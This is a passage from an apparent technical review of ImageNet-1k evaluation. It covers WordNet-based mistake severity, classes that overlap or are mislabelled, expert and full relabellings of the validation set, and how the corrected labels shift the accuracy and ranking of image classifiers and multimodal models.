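| 608 ImageNet classes | One | 30.6% | 7.07 |
| | Two | 29.8% | 6.95 |
| iNaturalist-19 | One | 36.4% | 2.39 |
| | Two | 35.3% | 2.15 |

The second network matters, because error and severity hardly changed when Jain and colleagues instead calculated the parents' probabilities by adding up the first network's class probabilities. Their result shows that a classifier can make milder mistakes without losing accuracy, but the method requires training and running two networks, and the improvement on the ImageNet classes is again small.

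More recent work still compares mistakes at equal accuracy. *H²EDL* (2026) reports a test on identifying aircraft models, where its training method was about as accurate as ordinary training. Of its wrong answers, 46.2% named an aircraft by the right manufacturer, compared with 38.9% for the ordinary network. These percentages are easier to interpret than an average height in the hierarchy. The two networks also made about the same number of mistakes, so extra mild mistakes can't explain the difference.

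### Can severity predict accuracy on unfamiliar pictures?

The strongest evidence for a hierarchical score comes from Shi and colleagues, who asked whether the severity of a model's mistakes on ImageNet predicts its accuracy on other kinds of pictures, such as drawings.

They reason that a model's mistakes show which features it relies on. A model that recognises ostriches by their long legs and necks will sometimes confuse them with flamingos or cranes, which are nearby in WordNet, while one that relies on the grass in the background will confuse them with lions. Relying on grass works well enough on ImageNet's photographs but fails on a sketch of an ostrich on white paper.

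Shi and colleagues first built an artificial example with four classes in two pairs. One feature placed the members of each pair close together. The other separated all four classes more clearly, but it did not reflect the pairs and was missing from the new data. A classifier that used the second feature had an error of 14% on the original data and 75% on the new data. One that used the first had errors of 33% and 32%, and its mistakes on the original data were half as severe. The severity of mistakes can therefore help predict a failure on new data that accuracy does not, but the example was designed to show this.

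They then tested 75 real models. Of these, 36 had learned from ImageNet's pictures and labels, and 39 were vision-language models, which learn from pictures with text. Instead of height, they used a distance based on the number n of classes below the common ancestor. Because every class has equal weight, it reduces to

distance = log₂ n

Confusing two retrievers carries a penalty of log₂ 5, or 2.3, and confusing a retriever with a tabby carries one of log₂ 158, or 7.3. The penalty was averaged over the mistakes alone.

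Four of the models show the pattern. The two ResNets learned from ImageNet's labels, and the two versions of CLIP, OpenAI's vision-language model, learned from pictures and captions. The distance per picture is the error rate times the severity.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mistake severity | Distance per picture | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 6.64 | 2.01 | 20.2% |
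| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 6.54 | 1.75 | 23.5% |
| CLIP RN50 | 57.9% | 6.33 | 2.66 | 33.2% |
| CLIP RN50x4 | 64.1% | 6.17 | 2.21 | 41.5% |

Mistake severity ranks the four models in the same order as accuracy on sketches, whereas ImageNet accuracy ranks both ResNets above both CLIP models. Shi and colleagues present this as a challenge to the old belief that hierarchical distance and accuracy rank models alike. But the organisers averaged hierarchical distance over all pictures, and that average still ranks these four exactly as top-1 accuracy does. The additional information comes from mistake severity, which averages over mistakes only and is the score Karthik and colleagues object to.

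Shi and colleagues used five further test sets. ImageNet-v2 contains new pictures collected by repeating the process used for ImageNet's test set. The other four, which differ more from ImageNet, contain sketches, artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified (ImageNet-A), and household objects in unusual positions and surroundings (ObjectNet). The table shows how strongly accuracy on each set correlates with ImageNet accuracy and with mistake severity, ignoring the sign.

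| Test set | All 75: accuracy | All 75: severity | Label-trained: accuracy | Label-trained: severity | Vision-language: accuracy | Vision-language: severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Sketches | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
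| ObjectNet | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Across all 75 models, severity is a far better predictor than accuracy on the four sets that differ most from ImageNet. But within each group of models, accuracy does about as well, except perhaps for vision-language models on ImageNet-A. Nearly all of severity's advantage therefore comes from comparing models across the two groups.

Accuracy fails in that comparison because training on ImageNet's own kind of photograph raises the label-trained models' accuracy there without helping them much with sketches. Shi and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. Someone who knows how each model was trained could use accuracy to compare models within each group. Severity is more useful when the training data are unknown, since one can compute it from the models' answers alone.

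Many of the 75 models are also closely related. Of the 39 vision-language models, 37 are versions of CLIP or its open-source counterpart, OpenCLIP, and five pairs among them are the same network saved after 31 and 32 rounds of training. All the models predate 2024. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication, so it isn't clear whether the relationship holds for newer kinds of model.

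One control suggests that WordNet itself contributes something. Shi and colleagues built 75 alternative hierarchies, each by grouping the classes according to one model's features, and used each to measure severity. The correlations remained high, averaging 0.77 for sketches and 0.93 for ObjectNet, but WordNet gave stronger correlations than even the best of the 75 on all four of the more distant sets.

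They also used the hierarchy in training. They trained only a network's last layer with a version of soft labels, then averaged it with a last layer trained in the ordinary way. For a ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 42.5% on ImageNet-R and from 79.5% to 79.8% on ImageNet itself. The other five networks gained less, typically one or two points on the test sets that differ more from ImageNet, and none lost accuracy on ImageNet. This is a better trade-off than Bertinetto and colleagues found, though they trained whole networks and tested them only on the kinds of picture the networks had been trained on.

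Severity would be easy to abuse as a target. Shi and colleagues point out that a model that always predicted the nearest wrong class would have very low severity but zero accuracy.

### When distance is a poor guide to cost

Most of these researchers justify hierarchical scores on the grounds that some mistakes do more harm than others. Bertinetto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a lamppost for a tree matters less than mistaking a person for a tree. Plaud and colleagues use the same example. But WordNet distance ranks these two mistakes the other way round. A person and a tree first share a category at "organism", while a lamppost is an artefact and first shares one with a tree at "whole", two levels further up.

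WordNet distance is more useful when the user's decision depends on the same groups that WordNet uses. Somebody who sorts holiday photographs into animals, buildings and food is unaffected if the model labels a beagle as a basset, and a shop that searches its catalogue for chairs can tolerate the wrong kind of chair. Flat accuracy understates how well a model suits these purposes, and distance corrects this. The correction is largest for pictures on which the model is unsure, because a confident model gives the same answer under almost any rule.

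A medical hierarchy has to group conditions by how they are treated. *H²EDL* contrasts confusing two kinds of harmless mole with calling a melanoma benign. A hierarchy that first separates malignant from benign would score the second mistake as far worse, while one that grouped skin marks by shape or colour might not. Because height is symmetric, even a good hierarchy scores calling a melanoma benign the same as calling a benign mole a melanoma, although the first can be fatal and the second usually leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

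ImageNet-1k has similar cases. The king snake is harmless to people and the Indian cobra is not, but both are snakes, so confusing them counts as a fairly small mistake in WordNet's hierarchy. Suppose a classifier gives 90% to king snake and 10% to cobra. By the proof of Karthik and colleagues, the rule based on height will pick "king snake". Now suppose we replace the heights with penalties a hiker might choose, say 100 for mistaking a cobra for a king snake and 1 for the reverse. Answering "king snake" then has an expected penalty of 0.10 × 100 = 10, and answering "cobra" has one of 0.90 × 1 = 0.9, so the rule picks "cobra" with the same network and probabilities.

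## Which classes overlap, although none is an ancestor of another?

The ancestor rule only excludes pairs of classes that WordNet connects by a chain of "is a kind of" links. The contest's organisers took it to mean that no two of the 1,000 classes overlap, but a picture can still have two correct answers if WordNet is missing a link that would connect two classes, or if the picture shows objects from two classes.

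In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) sorted the overlaps they found by how the classes are related. One class can be a special case of another, a part of it or a near-synonym for it, or the two can tend to appear in the same pictures.

### Special cases, parts, synonyms and companions

The meerkat is a kind of mongoose, but each has its own class. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) point out in *Bugs in the Data* that this contradicts the organisers' intention. If WordNet had placed the meerkat under the mongoose, the ancestor rule would have removed one of the two classes. "Bathtub" and "tub, vat" are a similar pair.

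ImageNet-1k has classes for the African elephant, the Indian elephant and the tusker, and one animal can be both a tusker and an African or Indian elephant. Kisel and colleagues list both elephants as special cases of tusker, while Luccioni and Rolnick describe tuskers as elephants with long tusks, most of them African. Neither description is quite right, because some elephants have no tusks and some tuskers are Indian elephants. "Tusker" names a feature and "African elephant" a species, so an "is a kind of" link between them would be false in either direction, and a more complete WordNet wouldn't have helped. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set and give other examples in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Some wall clocks are analog clocks and some cardigans are wool, but not all of them.

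Some classes overlap because one object is part of another. ImageNet has classes for both the space bar and the computer keyboard, and for both the car wheel and the sports car. Few photographs of a sports car don't show its wheels. WordNet records parts in a separate relation, which the ancestor rule didn't use.

"Laptop" and "notebook" are near-synonyms. WordNet defines a laptop as a portable computer small enough to use in your lap and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer". The distinction may once have mattered to buyers, but people now use the words interchangeably. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a zero-shot model, on the training pictures of both classes. It classified 36% of the laptop pictures as "laptop" and 45% as "notebook". It classified 66% of the notebook pictures as "notebook" and 17% as "laptop".

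If the pictures in two classes are indistinguishable, a classifier can only guess between them. The two classes have 100 validation pictures, so it will get about 50 of them wrong, which lowers its overall accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. A network trained on ImageNet can do better if it learns accidental differences between the two sets of pictures, but this doesn't make it any better at recognising computers.

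The anemone fish and the sea anemone are distinct in meaning, but a photograph of one usually shows the other because the fish lives among the anemone's tentacles. Microphones and stages also tend to appear together. Kisel and colleagues found a picture labelled "computer mouse" that also shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a desk, a printer and an iPod. No improvement to WordNet could remove this kind of overlap, because the problem is that the picture has only one label.

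### How many classes overlap?

To find the overlaps, Kisel and colleagues started from classes on which EfficientNet-L2, a strong image classifier, made many mistakes. They grouped these classes by hierarchical clustering, using training labels that an earlier project had produced with the same network, and then reviewed the clusters by hand. This left 151 classes in 48 groups, some of which fit more than one of the four relations.

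OpenCLIP's accuracy on the validation pictures was 73.47% for these 151 classes and 86.59% for the rest. If it had done as well on the 151 classes as on the others, its overall accuracy would have been two points higher. The gap was almost the same on the training pictures, at 75.44% against 88.02%. Overlap probably explains only part of the gap. Kisel and colleagues looked for overlaps among classes that EfficientNet-L2 often misclassified, and some of those would be difficult for another model even if their definitions were clear. The search could also have missed overlaps on which EfficientNet-L2 made few mistakes.

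Another approach is to let people give a picture several labels and count which labels occur together. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled validation pictures in this way and called pairs such as laptop and notebook "unresolvable distinctions". *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature* (2026) uses their labels to list ambiguous pairs. The table gives some of these pairs, with the share of each class's pictures that also have the other label.

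| First class | Second class | First also labelled second | Second also labelled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglass | Sunglasses | 87% | 91% |
| Laptop | Notebook | 86% | 89% |
| Tub | Bathtub | 79% | 38% |
| Convertible | Car wheel | 57% | 15% |
| Airliner | Wing | 38% | 36% |
| Cardigan | Wool | 12% | 7% |

The figures for near-synonyms are about as high as expected, but those for parts and special cases look too low, since every airliner has wings and every bathtub is a tub. One reason they are low is that Beyer and colleagues didn't send a picture to human annotators if six models all agreed with its original label, which happened for about half of the validation set. If all six agreed that a picture showed an airliner, for example, no annotator was asked whether it also showed a wing. Counts made this way therefore understate how many pictures have a second correct label.

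Sometimes the same photograph is in two classes. Kisel and colleagues found 29 pairs of identical pictures with different labels in the validation set. A classifier normally gives identical pictures the same answer, so it can't get both right. They also confirmed an earlier finding that 797 validation pictures are in the training set under a different label. Apparently the organisers removed duplicates only within each class. Without the identical pictures, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 85.3% for OpenCLIP and from 85.6% to 86.6% for EfficientNetV2. EfficientNetV2 had trained on ImageNet, so it had seen the 797 pictures with the other label.

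### Definitions that got lost

WordNet defines a sunglass as a burning glass, a lens for lighting fires with concentrated sunlight, but ImageNet's pictures for both this synset and the synset "sunglasses" show sunglasses. *Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata* (2018) credits this discovery to Tom White, who posted it on Twitter in 2017. The paper also describes two synsets for "maillot". One means tights for dancers or gymnasts and the other means a woman's one-piece bathing suit, but both classes contain pictures of bathing suits.

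This overlap could come from how the pictures were collected. WordNet separates the meanings of a word, but a search engine returns pictures of whatever people usually mean by it, and a worker could easily accept a picture of sunglasses under the heading "sunglass".

"Tiger cat" is a worse case. WordNet has two synsets with this name. It defines the one in ImageNet-1k as "a cat having a striped coat". The other, a medium-sized wildcat of Central and South America, is not one of the 1,000 classes. The pictures in the class show striped domestic cats, wildcats and tigers. Tigers have their own class, and so do tabbies, which WordNet defines as cats with a grey or tawny coat "mottled with black". Most striped cats would fit that definition too.

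| Label of the training pictures | OpenCLIP: tiger | OpenCLIP: tabby | OpenCLIP: tiger cat | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 0% | 76.4% | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| Tiger cat | 23.8% | 57.2% | 6.9% | 12.1% |
| Tiger | 99.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.7% |

OpenCLIP hardly ever mistakes a domestic cat for a tiger, since it labelled none of the tabbies as tigers. Kisel and colleagues therefore estimate that 23.8% of the "tiger cats" are tigers. A classifier that recognises one of these tigers gets no credit under flat accuracy. A hierarchical score also counts the correct answer as an error, with a height of 3, because the lowest common ancestor of the tiger and tiger cat synsets is "feline".

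Volkov and colleagues report that most pictures in the class "ear, spike, capitulum", which WordNet defines as the spike of a cereal plant, show corn on the cob. The class therefore overlaps with another class, "corn". Kisel and colleagues report that all 50 validation pictures for "canoe" show kayaks, although most of the training pictures show canoes. ImageNet-1k has no class for kayaks, so these pictures don't make "canoe" overlap with another class.

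### The wild animals

Luccioni and Rolnick asked 20 experts to check the 269 classes of wild animals, which have 13,450 validation pictures. All the experts had at least graduate-level training in the animals they judged. They first assessed whether each class's name and synonyms clearly defined a species or group, and whether the class overlapped with another. Then they judged every picture.

The experts found that 32 of the 269 classes (11.9%) overlapped with another and that 31 (11.5%) had no clear definition. They read the class names without looking at any model's mistakes, which supports the view that the overlaps are real. For example, "sand viper" is a synonym in the synsets for both the hognose snake and the horned viper, so a search for that name would find pictures for both classes.

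Luccioni and Rolnick found that 12.3% of the pictures showed an animal that didn't belong in the class. This figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because they accepted the label when the experts were evenly split. Error rates ranged from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. The rate was 15.5% for classes that cover a single species and 9.2% for classes that cover a wider group. In 16 classes, at least half of the pictures were mislabeled.

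Many of these mistakes come from the words in the synset. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" also means a young fox, and 92% of the pictures in the class are wrong, mostly because they show the young of other species. More than half of the "leaf beetle" pictures are wrong too, and many of those show other beetles sitting on a leaf, including ladybugs, which have their own class. The goldfinch class is for a bird of Europe, Africa and Asia, but 90% of its pictures are wrong, and most of those show the American goldfinch.

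Experts can't settle every case. One of them wrote that katydids are not crickets in the strict sense, but that people in Britain call them bush-crickets, so calling a katydid a cricket "isn't necessarily incorrect". The answer depends on whether the cricket class includes bush-crickets, which the synset doesn't specify.

### The weasel family

Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel the validation pictures of four related classes whose names overlap: weasel, mink, polecat and black-footed ferret. In American English, "weasel" can mean any member of the family, including the other three, and WordNet's definition (a small carnivorous mammal with short legs and a long body and neck) is broad enough to include them too. "Polecat" can mean the European polecat or a skunk. The synset for the black-footed ferret, a rare wild species, also contains the plain word "ferret", which most people use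 for the pet.

ImageNet has no class for the pet ferret, a domesticated form of the European polecat. The two can interbreed, and even experts may have trouble telling them apart.

| Class | Correct labels | What else the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| Mink | 68% | 30% too unclear to identify |
| Weasel | 44% | 16% polecats, 10% domestic ferrets, and 6% each of minks, otters and badgers |
| Polecat | 32% | 40% domestic ferrets |
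| Black-footed ferret | 2% | 80% domestic ferrets |

The 2% for the black-footed ferret represents a single picture. Luccioni and Rolnick's experts also put the error rate for this class at 98%, the highest for any wild animal. Across the four classes, 73 of the 200 labels are correct.

The expert labels also change which models look best. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues renamed the black-footed ferret class "domestic ferret" and tested models on the 159 pictures that then had one clear label among the four classes. The expert's label differed from the original for 47 of these pictures. The models included EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2, which had been trained on ImageNet's labels; SigLIP 2, a vision-language model; and GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 multimodal language model.

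| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, expert labels | Accuracy on the 47 changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 | 75.5% | 80.5% | 55.3% |
| EVA-02 | 73.6% | 80.5% | 57.5% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 67.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 84.3% | 74.5% |

The two networks trained on ImageNet come first with the original labels but last with the expert's. This is probably because the training set has the same confusions as the validation set, so these networks learned to label some ferrets "polecat". EVA-02 recognised 74% of the pictures originally in the ferret class, but only 60% of all the pictures that the expert identified as domestic ferrets. For SigLIP 2 the figure rose from 78% to 91%. The test is small and depends on one expert, but the differences are large, and they show that overlapping classes can favour models that have learned ImageNet's labelling patterns.

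### Merging, accepting either answer, or redefining

*Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) proposes to merge 42 categories into others. Both elephant classes would become part of the tusker class, tiger cat would become part of tabby, and space bar would become part of computer keyboard. Merging makes sense for laptop and notebook, but merging the elephants loses the distinction between two species. Merging also changes the test, because a model has fewer classes to choose from and a class made from two old ones has twice the weight in the overall score unless half of its pictures are removed. Merging would make no sense for classes that merely occur together, such as microphone and stage.

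A milder remedy keeps the 1,000 classes and changes only the scoring. If L is the set of correct labels for a picture and E is a list of equivalent pairs, the accepted answers are

L* = L ∪ {b : {a, b} ∈ E for some a in L}

In their 2026 paper, Kisel and colleagues use about a dozen such pairs. They include seashore and lakeshore, because a photograph seldom shows whether the water is a sea or a lake, and breastplate and cuirass, because the two look the same from the front.

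Equivalence can also be one-way. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) accept "Eskimo dog" for a picture labelled "Siberian husky", reasoning that all Siberian huskies are Eskimo dogs, but they don't automatically accept the reverse. Kisel and colleagues accept both, because most of the pictures labelled "Eskimo dog" show huskies. A model that answers "Siberian husky" for a picture labelled "Eskimo dog" can therefore be marked wrong under the first rule and right under the second.

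Treating classes as equivalent preserves comparisons with past results best. The pictures and classes stay the same, so anyone who still has an old model or its answers can calculate a new score. Without them, a published percentage can't be converted. Accepting more answers can raise a score but never lower it, and some real mistakes are counted as correct. For example, bookstore and library are treated as equivalent because their interiors look alike, so "library" is accepted even if a cash register in the picture suggests a bookstore. The list of equivalent classes can also change, so two scores are strictly comparable only if they use the same version. The data page for *ReImageNet*, the new labels by Volkov and colleagues, provides the list as a separate file with the date of its last update.

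Volkov and colleagues went further and redefined classes to fit the pictures in them. Their annotators looked through the pictures of a class before labelling them, wrote a definition that fitted, and changed the name if necessary. The team wanted the same person to see easily confused classes, so they first grouped classes by their parents in WordNet. They had to revise many groups by hand because classes with the same parent often had little to do with each other.

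They also had a rule for each kind of overlap. When one class was a special case of another, annotators chose the most specific class, and the more general one was then added automatically. They labelled a part and its whole separately. For near-synonyms they chose one of the names, and the scoring accepts either. With these labels many pictures have several correct answers, so Volkov and colleagues warn that the new scores cannot be compared directly with the single-label scores of the past decade.

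Renaming a class can correct its labels without changing its pictures. Changing "black-footed ferret" to "domestic ferret" raises the share of correctly labeled pictures in that class from 2% to 80%. A network trained on ImageNet gives the same answers after the change because it learned the class as a number, but a zero-shot model uses the name and has to be tested again. The new definitions are based on the validation pictures, so they may not fit the training set. For example, "kayak" describes every validation picture in the "canoe" class but not most of the training pictures. A redefined class may also no longer belong at its old place in WordNet, which matters when mistakes are scored by their distance in the hierarchy.

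Networks can also train on labels that allow for the overlaps. *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature* starts with training labels that allow several objects per picture, and tests two ways of adding the missing class when only one of an ambiguous pair is labelled. For a ResNet-50, the better method raised accuracy on the labels of Beyer and colleagues from 85.6% to 85.9%, and flat accuracy on the original labels hardly changed. Ordinary training scored 84.1% on the Beyer labels, so most of the improvement over it came from labelling several objects per picture.

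None of these remedies adds the missing pictures. Luccioni and Rolnick argue that relabelling is not enough, because many of the wrongly labelled animals belong to no class on the list and some classes would lose most of their pictures. Restoring the black-footed ferret class as WordNet defines it would require finding 49 new validation pictures of an endangered, mostly nocturnal animal, and testing older models again.

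## How much does one label per image misstate a model's accuracy?

About 12% of the labels in ImageNet-1k's validation set are wrong, and for another 31% of the pictures the label is right but isn't the only right answer. Volkov and colleagues arrived at these figures in August 2026, after relabelling all 50,000 pictures. How much this distorts accuracy depends on the model. With the new labels, the best networks trained on ImageNet score almost the same as before, while multimodal language models gain five or six percentage points.

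### Is the object there, or is it the best label?

An error rate of 12% is hard to reconcile with Russakovsky and colleagues' report that 99.7% of labels were correct. Their sample of 1,500 test images came from the same pool as the validation set, so at a rate of 12% they should have found about 180 errors instead of five. The two projects must have counted different things as errors.

The workers who first checked the pictures judged one class at a time. They saw no similar classes for comparison, as Kisel and colleagues point out, so they could reasonably accept any picture that roughly fitted. Beyer and colleagues found a feather boa labelled "quill", a school bus labelled "passenger car" and a wallet labelled "purse". Each label seems plausible until one sees the better class. Anyone who rechecks the labels by asking the same question will probably accept these pictures too.

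Volkov and colleagues asked which of the 1,000 classes each picture showed, and counted the original label as wrong if it was not among their answers. One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, an American snake that has evolved to look nearly the same. The annotators identified it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which a worker with only the viper's definition had no reason to do.

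The stricter question suits a benchmark better because a classifier always has to choose among all 1,000 classes. But it can be too strict, because the new annotators marked only objects that stand out at first viewing. A label for a small background object can therefore count as wrong even though the object is there.

### Three relabellings in 2020

People can't keep 1,000 classes in mind, so in *Are we done with ImageNet?* Beyer and colleagues used image classifiers to propose candidate labels and asked people to judge them side by side. They began with 19 models, which proposed an average of 13 labels per image. To find a smaller set, they compared the models' proposals with labels that five computer vision experts had given to 256 images. Six of the models together proposed 97.1% of the correct labels, with an average of only 7.4 candidates per image.

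Five online annotators answered yes, no or maybe for each candidate label. If an image had more than eight candidates, Beyer and colleagues used the WordNet hierarchy to divide them into several tasks. A statistical model estimated how reliable each annotator was and combined the answers accordingly. For animals, the original label also counted as a vote, because it indirectly draws on expert websites.

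The relabeling produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and left the other 3,163 with none. Beyer and colleagues then scored the original labels against the new ones, as if they were a classifier's answers, and got 90.02%. Two classifiers scored slightly higher, BiT-L with 90.54% and Noisy Student with 90.55%. BiT-L may have benefited from being one of the six models that proposed candidate labels, but Noisy Student was not among them.

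Recent progress also looked smaller on the new labels. Each point gained on the original labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half. From ResNet-152 to Noisy Student, accuracy rose by 10.1 points on the original labels and 5.8 on the new ones. Scores on the new labels start higher and so have less room to rise, which explains only part of this difference, since Noisy Student made 47% fewer errors than ResNet-152 by the original labels and 38% fewer by the new ones.

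Beyer and colleagues attribute much of the difference to models learning patterns in how the images were labelled. For each class, they calculated the accuracy of an imaginary model that knows every valid label for an image and picks one at random. This model would score 30% on "desktop computer", since most of these pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student scored 71%. Recognising computers better can't produce such a score, so the network must have learned which of several objects the label tends to name. This skill is less useful because, according to Volkov and colleagues, the label typically reflects the search that found the picture rather than the main object in it.

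Shankar and colleagues (2020) wanted to compare models with people. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that three experts reviewed every distinct prediction that about 70 models had made for 20,000 of the validation images. The experts found more than one valid label for roughly a fifth of the images. People also classified 1,000 of the images and were scored on multi-label accuracy, which counts any valid label as correct. Vasudevan and colleagues later corrected some of the labels and compared the best of these people with two models from 2022.

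| | All classes | Living things | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

The person scored lower than both models on living things, which include the 118 dog breeds, but higher than both on objects, where the lead over Greedy Soups was perhaps one or two images.

Tsipras and colleagues (2020) had non-experts check labels that several models proposed for 10,000 pictures, and about a fifth of the pictures had several labels. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports the main result, that top-1 accuracy was 10% lower on pictures with several labels than on pictures with one, but multi-label accuracy was the same on both. The models evidently recognised objects just as well in pictures with several labels, but often named a different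 object from the one in the original label. Since this affects about a fifth of the pictures, it lowers a model's overall accuracy by about two points.

### Mistakes that turn out to be right

By 2022 the best models made so few mistakes that people could review all of them. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed the mistakes of ViT-3B, a Google network with three billion parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. Its multi-label accuracy was 96.3% on the 20,000 pictures from the study by Shankar and colleagues, which left 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewers decided that 298 of these (44%) should not count against the model, because its answer was right or debatable or the label was faulty. After the review, its multi-label accuracy rose to 97.9%.

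Some decisions required research beyond the image. In one picture, the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no sign on it. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found the same car with the same style of number plate.

The 44% applies only to the mistakes that remained after images could have several correct labels. If ViT-3B's top-1 accuracy on the 20,000 pictures was the same as on the full set, about 2,100 of its predictions would count as mistakes under flat accuracy. Only 378 of them still counted as mistakes after the extra labels and the panel's review.

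A review of this kind can only raise a score. The panel looked only at pictures on which the model disagreed with the accepted labels, so it missed any errors the model and the labels shared, as Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that better models still need review. Greedy Soups, which had a top-1 accuracy of 90.9%, gave 198 answers that no one had reviewed before. The panel found 82 of them correct and another 10 impossible to judge fairly because of the label.

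The 378 remaining mistakes were real, and the panel called 41% of them major, meaning that a person who knows the classes would find them obviously wrong. The panel called 64% of the 378 fine-grained, meaning that the model had confused two similar classes. WordNet distance was a rough guide to which mistakes were fine-grained. When the answer and the label had the same parent, 81% of the mistakes were fine-grained, compared with 54% when their nearest common ancestor was three levels up. The panel also called a confusion between goblet and vase fine-grained, although their nearest common ancestor is four levels up.

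Peychev and colleagues automated this sorting so that they could apply it to 962 models. Their program takes each top-1 mistake and assigns the mildest explanation that fits:

1. The predicted class overlaps with the label by definition.
2. The predicted object is also in the picture.
3. The two classes are easy to confuse.
4. The picture shows something that has no class of its own, and the model named a similar class.
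5. The object is an unusual example of its class.
6. The model named something that often appears alongside what is in the picture.

For the third step, Peychev and colleagues reviewed all 1,000 classes by hand and formed 161 superclasses, each containing 2 to 31 classes that an untrained person could mix up. In the fourth step, the program searches the predicted class's siblings and ancestors in WordNet for a concept that fits the picture better. Any error left over after all the steps counts as a serious failure.

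Extra objects in the image explained up to 60% of a model's top-1 mistakes. Of the mistakes that remained after the first two steps, confusion between similar classes explained up to 88% of those involving living things and up to 50% of those involving artefacts. A smaller share of the more accurate models' mistakes were serious failures. Peychev and colleagues conclude that top-1 accuracy understates how good models are but still predicts well what kinds of mistake they make.

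This seems to contradict Bertinetto and colleagues, who found that newer networks' mistakes were as severe as older ones'. They measured severity by height in WordNet and counted any answer that differed from the label as a mistake. A correct answer that names a second object in the image can be very far from the label in WordNet. Such answers make up a larger share of the counted mistakes as models improve, which could hide a fall in real blunders.

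The sorting program has its own bias because it always chooses the mildest explanation. Of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes, the program left 62 unexplained that the human panel had explained. It chose the same explanation as the panel for 73% of the others.

### Relabelling all 50,000 pictures

Volkov and colleagues recruited seven annotators and trained them in-house. Each annotator worked through whole groups of classes based on WordNet's hierarchy, which flat accuracy ignores but which helped the annotators find errors in the labels. There were 97 groups, with a median of 7 classes. The largest contained all 59 bird classes, because birds have no convenient subdivisions like the terriers, hounds and retrievers among dogs.

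The annotators drew a box around each object and gave it one or more classes. They were shown boxes proposed by an object detector and the 20 classes OpenCLIP rated most probable, with example pictures of each class. At first they tried to mark everything, but the labels depended on how far each person zoomed in. One annotator, for example, found a sock in a picture of a fountain. The team therefore restricted the task to objects that people notice at once, and revised its guidelines many more times as new problems arose. A second pass over the pictures was still under way when the paper appeared.

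| Classes in the picture | Original label right | Original label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 | 31,448 |
| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 | 16,666 |
| None | 0 | 1,886 | 1,886 |

The share of wrong labels is

(2,763 + 1,387 + 1,886) / 50,000 = 6,036 / 50,000 = 12.1%

A third of the images show more than one class, and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. Flat accuracy assumes that each image shows exactly one class and is labeled correctly, which is true of only 57% of them.

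### What the new labels do to the scores

Volkov and colleagues tested ten models on the 48,114 pictures that show at least one class. EVA-02 and the two EfficientNets were trained on ImageNet's labels, the SigLIP models are zero-shot vision-language models, and the last three in the table are multimodal language models. DINOv3 was trained on pictures without labels, but here it classifies a picture by finding the most similar ones in ImageNet's training set, so its answers also come from ImageNet's labels. Ranks are in brackets.

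| Model | Original labels | New labels | One class, wrong label (2,763 pictures) | Single-object crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% (1) | 91.4% (1) | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% (2) | 90.5% (2) | 36.3% | 77.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% (3) | 88.2% (5) | 36.7% | 76.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 86.7% (4) | 89.0% (3) | 42.6% | 78.9% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% (5) | 87.7% (7) | 35.9% | 74.4% |
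| SigLIP 2 | 85.8% (6) | 88.4% (4) | 43.0% | 78.0% |
| SigLIP | 84.9% (7) | 87.9% (6) | 43.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% (8) | 77.6% (8) | 46.1% | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% (9) | 77.0% (9) | 45.7% | not tested |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% (10) | 74.9% (10) | 45.9% | 65.8% |

After relabelling, the multimodal language models gain 5.1 to 6.1 points, the SigLIP models 2.3 to 3.0, and the models that depend on ImageNet's labels at most 1.2. The top two and the bottom three keep their places. Among the five in between, the SigLIP models move up and the other two move down. Moderate corrections reordered these five because they were only 2.2 points apart before. The low scores of the multimodal language models also depend on how one matches their free-text answers to the classes, which relabelling doesn't affect.

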